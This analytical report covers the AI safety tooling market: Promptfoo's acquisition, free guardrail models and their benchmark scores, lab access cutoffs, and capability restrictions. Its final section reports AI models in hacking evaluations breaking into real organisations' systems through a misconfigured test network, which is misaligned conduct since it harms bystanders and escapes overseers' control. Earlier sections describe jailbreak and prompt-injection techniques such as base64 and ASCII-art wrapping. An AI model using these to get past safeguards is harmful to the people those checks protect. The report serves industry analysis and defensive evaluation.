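Webster and D'Angelo argue that joining OpenAI lets them improve security inside the models and the systems that run them. An outside tool can only help its users work around a model's faults. The fixes in Promptfoo's own reports include changes a customer can make, such as rewording the chatbot's instructions and adding guardrails. If the travel chatbot reveals the hotel address whenever a request arrives in base64, its developer can block base64, but the same weakness remains in every other application that uses the model. OpenAI can train the model to refuse such requests, which improves all those applications at once.

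OpenAI also has a strong commercial reason to want the tests to work, because companies will not let agents handle their data if the agents leak it. If Frontier runs red-team tests routinely, the tests will reach companies that would never have looked for a separate tool.

OpenAI could have obtained Promptfoo's findings through a contract instead of an acquisition. Gray Swan sells red teaming to several labs this way and remains independent. But a contract would not have made Promptfoo a standard part of Frontier, and Promptfoo's 23 employees would still have had to find funding for the free version.

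The argument against the sale is that a tester loses much of its value when a company it tests owns it. On a personal blog, Basil Brightmoor (2026) gives the example of a company that uses Promptfoo to check an application built on an OpenAI model. Before the purchase, the company could tell its customers that an independent tool had found no serious weakness. Now it has to admit that the model's supplier owns the tool. Brightmoor argues that the results may persuade fewer people even if the software works exactly as before.

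How much this matters depends on who reads the report. A developer who runs Promptfoo on her own chatbot loses little, because she wants a long list of real problems and can check each one in the log. An auditor or customer wants to know that nothing serious is missing, and has to trust the tool for that. The plan for Frontier to supply both the agents and the records of their tests makes the problem more pressing, because the company responsible for an agent's faults will also control the search for them.

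Because the code is open, an outsider could run the same attacks with a different grader and notice if OpenAI had adjusted the grading to favour its own models. A missing attack is much harder to spot. If a new trick works on OpenAI's models but not on Claude, and Promptfoo's staff take six months to write a plugin for it, OpenAI's models will look safer than they are in the meantime. Nobody outside could tell whether the delay was deliberate or the team was busy.

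Nothing suggests that OpenAI has done this, and other developers can write the missing plugin themselves. But to replace a neutral tester, they would have to do so regularly, without the team that used to do it. Companies that need to convince an outsider would be wise to run a second tool from a supplier that does not make models. Since Promptfoo's rivals were sold to Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and others, that supplier is increasingly likely to be a large security company that also sells a filter.

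## Free safety classifiers and in-house security tools released by labs

A lab can enter a safety startup's market by releasing its own tools. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a free, downloadable guardrail model that does much the same job as the filters startups sell. Four months later Anthropic added a tool to its Claude subscriptions that finds security flaws in software, and shares in security companies fell the same day.

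### A guardrail that reads the rules

OpenAI and Meta both offer free guardrails. OpenAI runs a moderation service that checks text for harmful content, and Meta has let developers download Llama Guard since 2023. OpenAI trained its moderation classifiers on thousands of examples of safe and unsafe text, which it had labelled according to a policy. The classifiers learn the rules from these examples rather than from the policy itself, so OpenAI has to retrain them whenever a rule changes, according to its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025).

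gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy together with the text to check. Suppose the moderators of a gaming forum want to remove posts that help people cheat. They write a page that defines cheating and adds that users may still ask how the game catches cheats. Their software sends this page to the model with every new post. The model works out how the policy applies and returns a verdict along with its reasoning, so the moderators can see why it objected to a post. If they change their minds about a rule, they edit the page. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the nonprofit ROOST, explains how to word such policies.

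The model comes in two sizes, 120b and 20b. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and deploy it, so a startup can build a product on it. OpenAI first developed the method for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding a model for matching the judgments of human experts. In some launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its computing for this kind of safety reasoning.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a main test in which each model received several policies at once and an answer counted as correct only if it was right on all of them. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, against 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode and 32.5% for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b. These numbers look low because the scoring is strict. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86%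 of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time. Safety Reasoner, a better version that OpenAI kept for itself, scored 52.2%.

OpenAI also tested the models on ToxicChat, a public set of users' messages to a chatbot. The smaller model had an F1 score of 79.9% and GPT-5 had 81.0%. F1 combines the share of harmful messages a model catches with the share of flagged messages that are harmful.

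OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model's reasoning takes time and computing power, which makes it hard to run on everything a large platform publishes. Internally, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the text that needs a closer look, and in some cases it runs the slower check in the background while the user reads the answer.

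The report describes a third weakness. In one test, user messages were designed to make the model write "access granted" against its instructions. The smaller model resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the ordinary gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI considers this less important because it does not recommend the model for chatting with users. But a guardrail also processes text written by attackers, so anyone relying on it should test it with hostile input first.

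### Free and commercial guardrails compared

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 guardrails and general models from 17 developers. None of the three authors sells guardrails, and the UK's AI Security Institute gave the project a grant. The paper points out that, by contrast, the company Guardrails AI published a ranking in 2025 that put its own products at the top of most categories.

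They assembled 1,100 clearly harmful prompts for the main test, in 11 categories such as self-harm, hate speech and biological weapons, and 300 clearly harmless ones. They wrote some prompts by hand, took some from existing collections and generated the rest with a model. They ran the test five times. The table shows the results for six guardrails.

| Guardrail | How developers get it | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per prompt |
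|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | Free download | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| Lakera Guard, default settings | Commercial, with a free tier | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Free download | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.51 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Free service | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Free download | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 |
| Microsoft's Azure text filter | Commercial | 52.9% | 1.7% | Not measured |

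Lakera Guard caught about as many harmful prompts as gpt-oss-safeguard but flagged a fifth of the harmless ones. It was more than twice as fast, which matters when a chatbot's questions and answers are both checked. A paying customer might get fewer false alarms by changing the settings. The Azure figures come from a single run, and two commercial products are too few to judge the market. But the best free models were good enough that a vendor would struggle to charge for catching obvious abuse.

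A specialised model isn't necessary. OpenAI's free general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 0.3% of harmless ones. Waibl and colleagues gave it only a couple of short sentences asking whether a prompt was harmful. It did no worse than Qwen3Guard in statistical tests, but took almost four times as long.

Results varied much more for disguised attacks. Waibl and colleagues wrapped both harmful and harmless requests in jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past a model's safety training. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the harmful requests but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. Lakera could reasonably reply that some customers want this. A bank, for example, loses little by blocking every chatbot message written in base64, because its honest customers don't write that way.

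Lakera Guard did better on prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that a model processes. It caught 95.6% of these attacks but also flagged 14.4% of harmless texts. PIGuard, a detector that developers can run on their own machines, caught 92.1% and flagged only 0.3%. The general models did much worse, though Waibl and colleagues had prompted them to look for harm, not injections. The study did not test gpt-oss-safeguard on jailbreaks or injections.

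### What a free model does to a price

The numbers in this example are invented. A dating app checks 50 million messages a month and pays a vendor $0.0005 per check, or $25,000 a month. If it switches to a free guardrail model, it pays $3,650 a month to rent two processors at $2.50 an hour each, plus $12,000 a month for an engineer's time to keep the system running. The total is $15,650, so the app saves $9,350 a month.

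The processor bill is realistic. Fifty million checks a month is about 19 a second. When Waibl and colleagues ran guardrails on their own processor, handling many prompts at once, each prompt took between 2 and about 100 milliseconds. Two processors running even the slowest of these models could barely keep up with the app's average load, and would fall behind at peak hours. Running gpt-oss-safeguard-20b through an outside supplier cost them about 8 cents per thousand prompts, which would be roughly $3,900 a month for the app. But their prompts were short, and a long policy would cost more because the model processes it with every message.

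To keep the app, the vendor could cut its price to $15,650. But a second vendor can download the same free model and share one engineer among twenty customers. Serving the app would cost it $3,650 plus $600, or $4,250, so it can charge $10,000 and still make a good profit. A third vendor can then offer $8,000. If all three products are equally good, the price keeps falling towards $4,250. The free model speeds up this commoditization because new vendors no longer have to train their own guardrail.

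Large customers have the most reason to leave the vendor for the free model. A small forum that makes two million checks a month pays the vendor $1,000, far less than it would pay an engineer. At the costs in this example, running the free model is cheaper only above about 31 million checks a month.

The vendor can still charge for a more accurate model. Suppose the free model wrongly blocks one harmless message in 200, and the vendor's, tuned to the way people flirt, wrongly blocks one in 500. On 50 million messages a month, nearly all harmless, the vendor's model would make about 150,000 fewer mistakes. If one in ten of those mistakes leads to a complaint that costs the app $1 to handle, the better model saves the app $15,000 a month, so the app should stay with the vendor even at the old price. But the vendor would have to prove the difference on the app's own messages, since several free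 models flagged almost none of the obviously harmless prompts in the BELLS-O test.

Startups can also sell guardrails that they keep updating against new attacks. Of the 19 systems that Waibl and colleagues tested on jailbreaks, 17 caught fewer than half of the requests written as ASCII art. Gray Swan can use the attacks submitted to its competition to update its guardrail as attackers change their methods, while a free model stays the same until someone retrains it.

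### Independence, support and liability

Some buyers want a guardrail from a different company than the one that made the model. If OpenAI overlooks a kind of harm when it trains a chatbot, it may overlook the same harm when it trains the guardrail. The free tools do miss much of some kinds of harm. OpenAI's moderation service caught only 38% of prompts asking for help with manipulating people, and Llama Guard 4 caught 42% of hate speech.

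But a guardrail can also benefit from having the same maker as the model whose output it checks. Waibl and colleagues had generated some of their harmful prompts with a Mistral model, and a small Mistral model then scored highest, at about 97%. When they paraphrased those prompts, its score dropped to 94%, while other models' scores barely changed. The small model had probably been detecting the other Mistral model's style. This was one case, but it suggests that a lab's guardrail might be unusually good at detecting harmful output from the lab's own models.

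Free classifiers also let buyers check a lab's models with tools that the lab didn't make. A developer building on OpenAI's models can check them with Alibaba's Qwen3Guard or IBM's Granite Guardian, and can run two guardrails from different makers for little more than the cost of computing. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the buyer writes the policy and runs the model on its own machines, so OpenAI has less control over the results than it has over Promptfoo's cloud service.

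Vendors also advertise that their products cover several labs' models. This matters little for a text filter, because any guardrail can check text from any model. It matters more for an agent monitor such as Apollo Research's Watcher Live, which has to keep working when Anthropic changes Claude Code or OpenAI changes Codex. gpt-oss-safeguard handles only text and doesn't come with connections to either coding agent.

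Support and liability cover are harder to get for free. The Apache licence disclaims all warranties, so if gpt-oss-safeguard misses a threat and someone gets hurt, the dating app can't recover its losses from OpenAI. A paid vendor will provide support at night and may accept some liability, though contracts often cap it at a year's fees. For the app that would be $300,000, which would cover little of the cost of a serious lawsuit. A large company may place more value on having a vendor's name and test records to show a regulator.

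Many users of free guardrails would never have bought one, so giving it to them takes no sales from startups. ROOST, which worked with OpenAI on its open-weight safety models, has $27 million to build safety tools for platforms without access to the moderation products that large companies use, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced free, ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, which let a volunteer who runs a homework forum, for example, use rules she could not have written herself.

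OpenAI had already paid to develop the method for its own use, so it could give the model away at little extra cost. The model is also a free alternative for customers of Lakera and Gray Swan.

### Claude Code Security and the fall in share prices

Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026) announced Claude Code Security on February 20, 2026, as a limited preview for business customers. The tool looks for vulnerabilities in a customer's software, not in AI models. Claude follows data through the program to find mistakes that depend on how its parts interact, whereas ordinary scanners compare code with a list of known mistakes, such as a password left in a file. It then tries to disprove each finding, rates the severity of those that remain and suggests a fix, which a person must approve.

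Anthropic reported that it had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software, some of them decades old. It offered maintainers of such software free, faster access. It also acknowledged that the same abilities could help attackers. Labs have since limited who can use their strongest cyber models because of this risk.

OpenAI had launched a similar tool, Aardvark, about four months earlier. SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026) reported that Aardvark also tests vulnerabilities in an isolated environment to see how hard they would be to exploit. Google had its own tool, CodeMender.

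Investors reacted to Anthropic's announcement within hours. JFrog, which helps companies manage and check the components in their software, fell 24.6% from open to close that Friday, according to Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity*. The code platform GitLab fell 8.7%, Okta 8.3% and CrowdStrike 7.3%. CrowdStrike lost another 9.8% on Monday, February 23, according to Choe's *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (2026). Zscaler fell nearly 10% and Okta more than 6%, according to B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026).

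The new tool did not threaten all these companies equally. Okta manages logins and CrowdStrike detects attacks on running computers, and Claude Code Security does neither. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, called the fall in share prices a "panic-driven, narrative-led selloff" (Singh, 2026). Forrester, a research firm, agreed that the market had overreacted on identity and network security, but thought companies selling code scanners had suffered real damage.

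Investors had other reasons to sell. President Trump had announced 15% tariffs over the weekend, and the S&P 500 fell 1% on Monday. Fortune (2026) relayed The Wall Street Journal's view that a post about a gloomy hypothetical AI scenario had also contributed to that day's fall. Stocktwits' *CRWD, PANW, ZS, Other Cybersecurity Stocks Fall Hard On New AI Scare* noted that Palo Alto Networks had published weak results earlier in the week. Software shares had also been falling for weeks over fears about AI, and CrowdStrike's were down a quarter since the start of the year.

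Anthropic's tool probably caused much of Friday's losses, given the timing and the size of JFrog's fall. Monday's losses are harder to explain. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the shares recovered somewhat in the following days.

Forrester argues that the threat is serious because Anthropic can bundle its scanner with Claude. Microsoft once added security products to licences that companies were already buying, and its competitors then had to justify a separate bill. Anthropic's scanner only has to be good enough that a finance director asks why the company also pays for another one. Forrester thinks Anthropic's aim is to make customers trust the code that Claude writes, so that they use Claude more, rather than to take over the market for code security.

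According to CSIS, Claude Code Security examines source code before release, so it cannot easily tell whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in the finished system, and it misses mistakes in how a company sets up its servers. CSIS also says that it can report flaws that aren't there and that attackers may hide instructions in the code it reads. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, argued that security needs an "independent" platform. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Claude Code Security raises the same problem as OpenAI's ownership of Promptfoo, because customers who write software with Claude would also rely on Claude to find its mistakes.

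### Effects on startups

Labs also give away tools for testing models. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source program in which one AI model holds long conversations with another, often simulating a user or a company's computer system, and a third scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. A deployer who wants a rough idea of how a model behaves can now run Petri instead of hiring an evaluator. But a lab that wants to convince others still needs an outside evaluator's judgment.

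There is little evidence that free tools have forced startups to cut prices, change their products or close. Most of these firms are private and negotiate prices with each customer, so a discount would rarely become public. Share prices reflect investors' fears rather than what customers have done. Lakera offers some of its checks for free, but free tiers are a common way to attract customers, so this is probably weak evidence of competition from the labs.

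The sales of guardrail startups to security companies are weak evidence too. Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and the other buyers announced all six deals listed above before OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, so that release can't have caused them. F5 agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI even though Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service were already free. F5 was buying a team, customers and a product it could add to its own, none of which a downloadable model provides.

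Startups bought by security companies can still face competition from the labs. Snyk bought Invariant Labs eight months before Anthropic announced Claude Code Security, and CSIS lists Snyk among the companies whose main business the tool could severely damage.

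## How labs have withdrawn or limited access to their models

A lab can also harm a startup by refusing to sell it a model. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of its supply of Claude to Windsurf, a coding tool, and two months later it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, another coding tool, but later reversed the decision. None of the three customers was a safety startup, and neither lab said it was reacting to a finding about its models' safety. But safety startups that build on the labs' models, or test them through the API, have to accept much the same terms of service.

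### Windsurf

Windsurf is a coding tool that lets programmers choose which AI model they use. In early June 2025, days after Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, Anthropic withdrew nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

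Windsurf stopped offering Claude models to free and trial users unless they connected their own Anthropic accounts. It also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to encourage users to switch. It soon found other companies that could supply the older Claude models, but not the new Claude 4, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had offered to pay for all the capacity it needed.

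Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company made the decision because it was short of computing power and because "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Windsurf also competed with Claude Code. But van Klinken (2025) pointed out in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* that, as far as the public knew, Windsurf was still an independent company.

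Windsurf lost its access to Claude because of an expected sale to OpenAI that never happened. Its executives joined Google instead, and the startup merged with another software company, Cognition. Anthropic had a sensible reason to worry about the sale, since OpenAI could have learned a lot from the code Claude wrote for Windsurf's users. But Windsurf had no way to check how short of computing power Anthropic really was.

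### OpenAI's use of Claude

On August 1, 2025, Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. According to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025), Anthropic said that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms of service by using Claude Code before the release of GPT-5. OpenAI had also connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that the comparisons covered coding, creative writing, and how the models handled sensitive subjects such as self-harm and defamation. OpenAI replied that testing rival models to measure progress and improve safety was industry standard.

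Anthropic agreed in part, and said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Crouse reports this as a promise to OpenAI, but according to The Decoder, Anthropic did not clarify whether OpenAI would qualify for that access.

Safety testing is hard to separate from competition. Suppose OpenAI sends the same 1,000 dangerous requests to Claude and GPT-5, and Claude refuses 950 while GPT-5 refuses 900. This is a safety evaluation, but if OpenAI then trains GPT-5 to refuse the requests that only Claude refused, it has also used Claude to improve a competing product. Anthropic would see the same 1,000 requests whether or not OpenAI did this.

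Some safety startups have the same problem on a smaller scale. An evaluator that only publishes its results clearly isn't competing with Anthropic, but Gray Swan uses the attacks it collects to improve a guardrail it sells. Under Anthropic's statement, Anthropic would decide which of these activities counted as a safety evaluation.

### Cursor

In June 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. SpaceX, which had merged with Grok developer xAI in February, wanted a coding tool that could compete with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex (Fortune, 2026). The purchase closed on August 14. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12.

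OpenAI decided to withdraw its models from Cursor after SpaceX acquired the company, saying in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. xAI had trained its own models on the output of OpenAI's models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). Cursor's contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days, but said it would not supply any future models.

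The cut-off threatened Cursor less than Anthropic's had threatened Windsurf. OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders. Developers could also have kept using those models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts. Even so, Truell said Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure for our business" (The Indian Express, *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*, 2026). The research firm IDC argued in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that OpenAI's decision had turned model access into a tool for competing.

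On November 12 OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new cutoff date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* (2026). On December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build. The tool now offers all the GPT-6 models, including Astra, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections covering how SpaceX could use its models and their output. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

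OpenAI did not explain why it had changed its mind. Clubic relays guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wants more revenue before it goes public and that SpaceX may hope to rent computing power to OpenAI. Anthropic reportedly already pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. This could help explain why Anthropic promised to keep increasing Cursor's supply of Claude under SpaceX, although it had cut off Windsurf over a rumour.

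SpaceX was worth more than $2 trillion and had something the labs needed. The fictional Larkfield would have much less to offer a lab that decided to stop supplying it.

### Bans on competing products

Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service", including to train competing models, without its express approval. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reproduces the clause. Read literally, it could cover many safety and security startups. A company that builds a code scanner on Claude, for instance, is competing with Claude Code Security. Anthropic has good commercial reasons to tolerate such customers, since they pay for Claude, but the clause gives it grounds to cut them off if its priorities change.

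OpenAI's services agreement has a narrower ban, which forbids customers to use a model's output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products, except under a "Permitted Exception". OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) allowed customers to develop models that mainly classify data, as long as they did not distribute or sell them.

This matters for guardrails, which are classifiers. Suppose Larkfield asks an OpenAI model to label 100,000 messages as safe or harmful and trains a small guardrail on the labels. In 2023, the exception would have allowed Larkfield to filter its own chatbot with the guardrail, but not to sell the guardrail. Larkfield could argue that its guardrail doesn't compete with OpenAI's products, but this is harder to argue now that OpenAI offers a moderation service and gives away gpt-oss-safeguard.

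### Limits on attack testing

OpenAI's agreement also forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". Red teamers try to do this, for example with Promptfoo's base64 attacks. OpenAI accepts some of this testing, since it recommends Promptfoo to developers, and evaluators it hires have its permission. But someone who tests the model without a contract and publishes an embarrassing result has to rely on OpenAI's goodwill.

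Both labs can suspend accounts. Anthropic's terms, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, let it do so if it "reasonably believes" that its services are under attack, or that a customer or any of the customer's users is breaking certain rules. Suppose Larkfield tests chatbots for twenty companies through one Anthropic account. If it sent a single batch of questions about biological weapons for one client, Anthropic could suspend the account, which would stop Larkfield's work for all twenty.

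Larkfield might recover little money even if the suspension was a mistake. OpenAI's business terms limit the company's liability to what the customer spent in the previous twelve months, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. If Larkfield spends $5,000 a month on OpenAI's models, it could expect at most about $60,000, even if it lost more than that in sales.

A lab can also slow a tester down without suspending it. Rate limits cap how many requests an account can send in a given time, and OpenAI forbids customers from bypassing them. Suppose Larkfield wants to run 300 attacks, each a conversation of 20 messages, and repeat each one ten times because models don't always give the same answer. That test needs 60,000 requests, which would take two hours at 500 requests a minute but just over four days at 10 a minute.

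In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that the fear of losing an account or being sued discourages people from testing models and publishing what they find. They asked AI developers to offer a legal safe harbour, which would protect researchers from lawsuits over good-faith safety research, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts from suspension.

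The technical part of a safe harbour is harder to provide, because a researcher testing whether a model will explain how to make a toxin sends the same messages as someone who wants the toxin. Labs would have to check researchers' identities in advance or give suspended researchers a quick way to appeal. A safe harbour also wouldn't oblige a lab to raise its rate limits or share an unreleased model.

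### Prices and retired models

Labs routinely end customers' access to models by retiring them. On June 11, 2026, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3 and several related models in its API on December 11, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). OpenAI doesn't need a competitive motive to retire old models, because running them ties up computing power that it could use for better ones. But a retirement can affect a startup's finances as much as a new competitor can.

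Suppose Larkfield's guardrail runs on GPT-5 mini and each check uses 500 input tokens and 40 output tokens. At GPT-5 mini's prices of $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, a thousand checks cost about 20 cents. OpenAI's recommended replacement, GPT-6.1 Terra, costs $1 and $5, so a thousand checks would cost 70 cents. Larkfield charges $1 per thousand checks, so its margin would fall from about 80 cents to 30 cents.

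The cheaper GPT-6 Luna would cost 7 cents per thousand checks and increase Larkfield's margin, but Larkfield would first have to test whether Luna catches as many harmful messages. If it had fine-tuned GPT-5 mini on its own collection of attacks, it would also have to replace that version, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the original model.

Retirements also make test results harder to compare. A company that used Promptfoo with GPT-5 as the grader in 2025 can't repeat the test with the same grader after December 11. If its 2027 results look better, the application may have improved, or the new grader may be more lenient.

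From December 1, 2026, Google sends requests for two retired models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to newer ones, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). This keeps customers' software running, but a firm that tests Gemini 2.5 Pro every week could start testing a different model without knowing it.

### Models with restricted cyber abilities

In 2026 labs began to reserve their models' strongest hacking abilities for organisations they approve. The public version of Astra, which OpenAI released in September, refuses advanced cyber requests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI planned to loosen these safeguards for some users through its Daybreak programme. Anthropic also restricts the strongest cyber abilities of its Mythos models to approved organisations.

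Labs have a strong reason to limit access to their models. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital fix it or help a criminal exploit it, and the lab may not learn of the criminal's use until after the attack. The lab could then suspend the criminal's account, but that wouldn't undo a theft of patients' records. Engadget reported that OpenAI had slowed Astra's development after the Hugging Face break-in.

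Security startups without approval may lose customers to those that have it. Suppose two firms offer to look for flaws in the hospital's software, but only one can use Astra's full abilities. If that firm finds 70 of 100 serious flaws and the other finds 40, the hospital should hire the first. The second firm can't close the gap by working harder or paying more for the public version. Similarly, a red-teaming firm can't tell customers how well their defences would hold up against the strongest models if the firm has never used those models.

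OpenAI and Anthropic also sell or are developing their own security tools, so they decide which of their competitors may use their best models. Even a lab that tries to be fair will probably find it easier to vet a large security company than a startup with a dozen employees. Labs could publish their criteria, answer applications by a deadline and let an outside body hear appeals. These steps could reduce the conflict of interest without giving unvetted users access to the models.

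### What a startup can do

Using several suppliers is the most obvious protection against losing access to a model. Cursor could have survived without OpenAI because most of its traffic went to other models, while Windsurf lost a model it recommended to its users. A guardrail company can prepare by testing its product on two labs' models, so that it can switch if one becomes unavailable. But a second supplier doesn't help an evaluator hired to test Claude.

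A startup can also run an open-weight model on its own machines. The developer can't retire a copy the startup already has, and the startup's computing costs don't depend on a lab's prices. This works well for graders and guardrails, since free models did well in the BELLS-O comparison, but the startup's model may fall behind newer closed ones. The startup also can't learn how a closed model behaves by testing an open one.

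Other startups, such as Promptfoo, ask each customer to connect its own account with the lab. The customer pays the lab directly, so one customer's suspension doesn't affect the others. Windsurf and Cursor had this option as a fallback. This arrangement is less convenient for customers, and the startup can no longer earn a margin by buying model access in bulk and reselling it.

A negotiated contract can guarantee notice. Cursor's contract gave its users 76 days to prepare, while Windsurf's users had less than a week. But Cursor's contract also let OpenAI cancel because Cursor had a new owner, and it did not require OpenAI to supply new models during the notice period. Ownership clauses are especially important for safety startups because so many of their competitors have been sold.

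## Irregular: one testing firm, several lab customers and a shared failure

Labs can also suffer when a startup they rely on makes a mistake. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests how well AI models can hack, accidentally left some of its simulated networks connected to the internet. Models from its customers Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used that connection to break into real organisations' systems. Irregular largely left it to the labs to tell the public. Three did so within about a week of each other in the summer of 2026. Google waited until September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported the story.

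### Hacking tests on a made-up company

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, in late 2023. In September 2025 it raised $80 million at a valuation of $450 million in a round led by Sequoia Capital, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026). Press reports name venture firms and individuals among its investors, but no frontier lab. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and government agencies, according to CTech's *OpenAI and Anthropic incidents put Israeli AI security startup Irregular at center*.

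Irregular runs capture-the-flag exercises for the labs. It builds a private network for a fictional company and puts secret information, called the flag, on one of the machines. The model has to break in and retrieve it. No real company uses the machines, so the model can try anything without hurting anyone, provided the network isn't connected to outside systems.

The labs switch off some of their usual safeguards for these tests, because testing a model that refuses to hack would reveal little about its abilities. This makes isolating the network especially important. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on the configuration of the test environment, although it needed several layers of defence.

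Before a release, Irregular typically has only 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations or more on the new model and at least one other for comparison, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Anthropic has its own cyber tests but says outside partners offer more varied scenarios than it could build alone.

### How the tests reached real organisations

One of Irregular's scenarios tests whether a model could help a malicious employee get at a medium-sized company's confidential data. Irregular's engineers made up the company's name without noticing that it matched a real website's address. The labs' models had internet access, although their instructions stated otherwise. In most runs they attacked the simulated company, as intended, but in a few they attacked the real one.

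Irregular put the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic reported similar figures in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It first reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. The six runs affected three organisations. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

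Irregular wrote that the problem came from "a single evaluation scenario" and that the labs' disclosures were "not materially separate incidents". But Anthropic had reported a different fictional scenario for each of its three incidents, and Irregular's post dealt mainly with the only one that involved a company with the same name as the target. "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident," Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

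The connection had also been open for months before either company noticed it in late July. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

### Who knew, and when

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Irregular's tests. Anthropic started searching its own records two days later, found its three incidents by July 24 and told Irregular on July 27. The fault was therefore discovered by a customer rather than by the company responsible for the network. OpenAI (2026) reported hearing from Irregular on July 29. Google heard at the end of the month, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

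| Lab | How it learned | When it told the public | Cause it gave at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review, July 23–24 | July 30 | A misunderstanding with Irregular left the internet accessible |
| OpenAI | From Irregular, July 29 | August 4 | A misconfigured test environment |
| Meta | From Irregular, late July | First week of August | A misconfigured test environment |
| Google | From Irregular, end of July | September 18 | Gemini treated real sites as part of the test |

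In the first week of August, a reporter asked Irregular whether any other clients had experienced the problem. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that they could not "go into further details", according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular had told Google about its incidents only days earlier.

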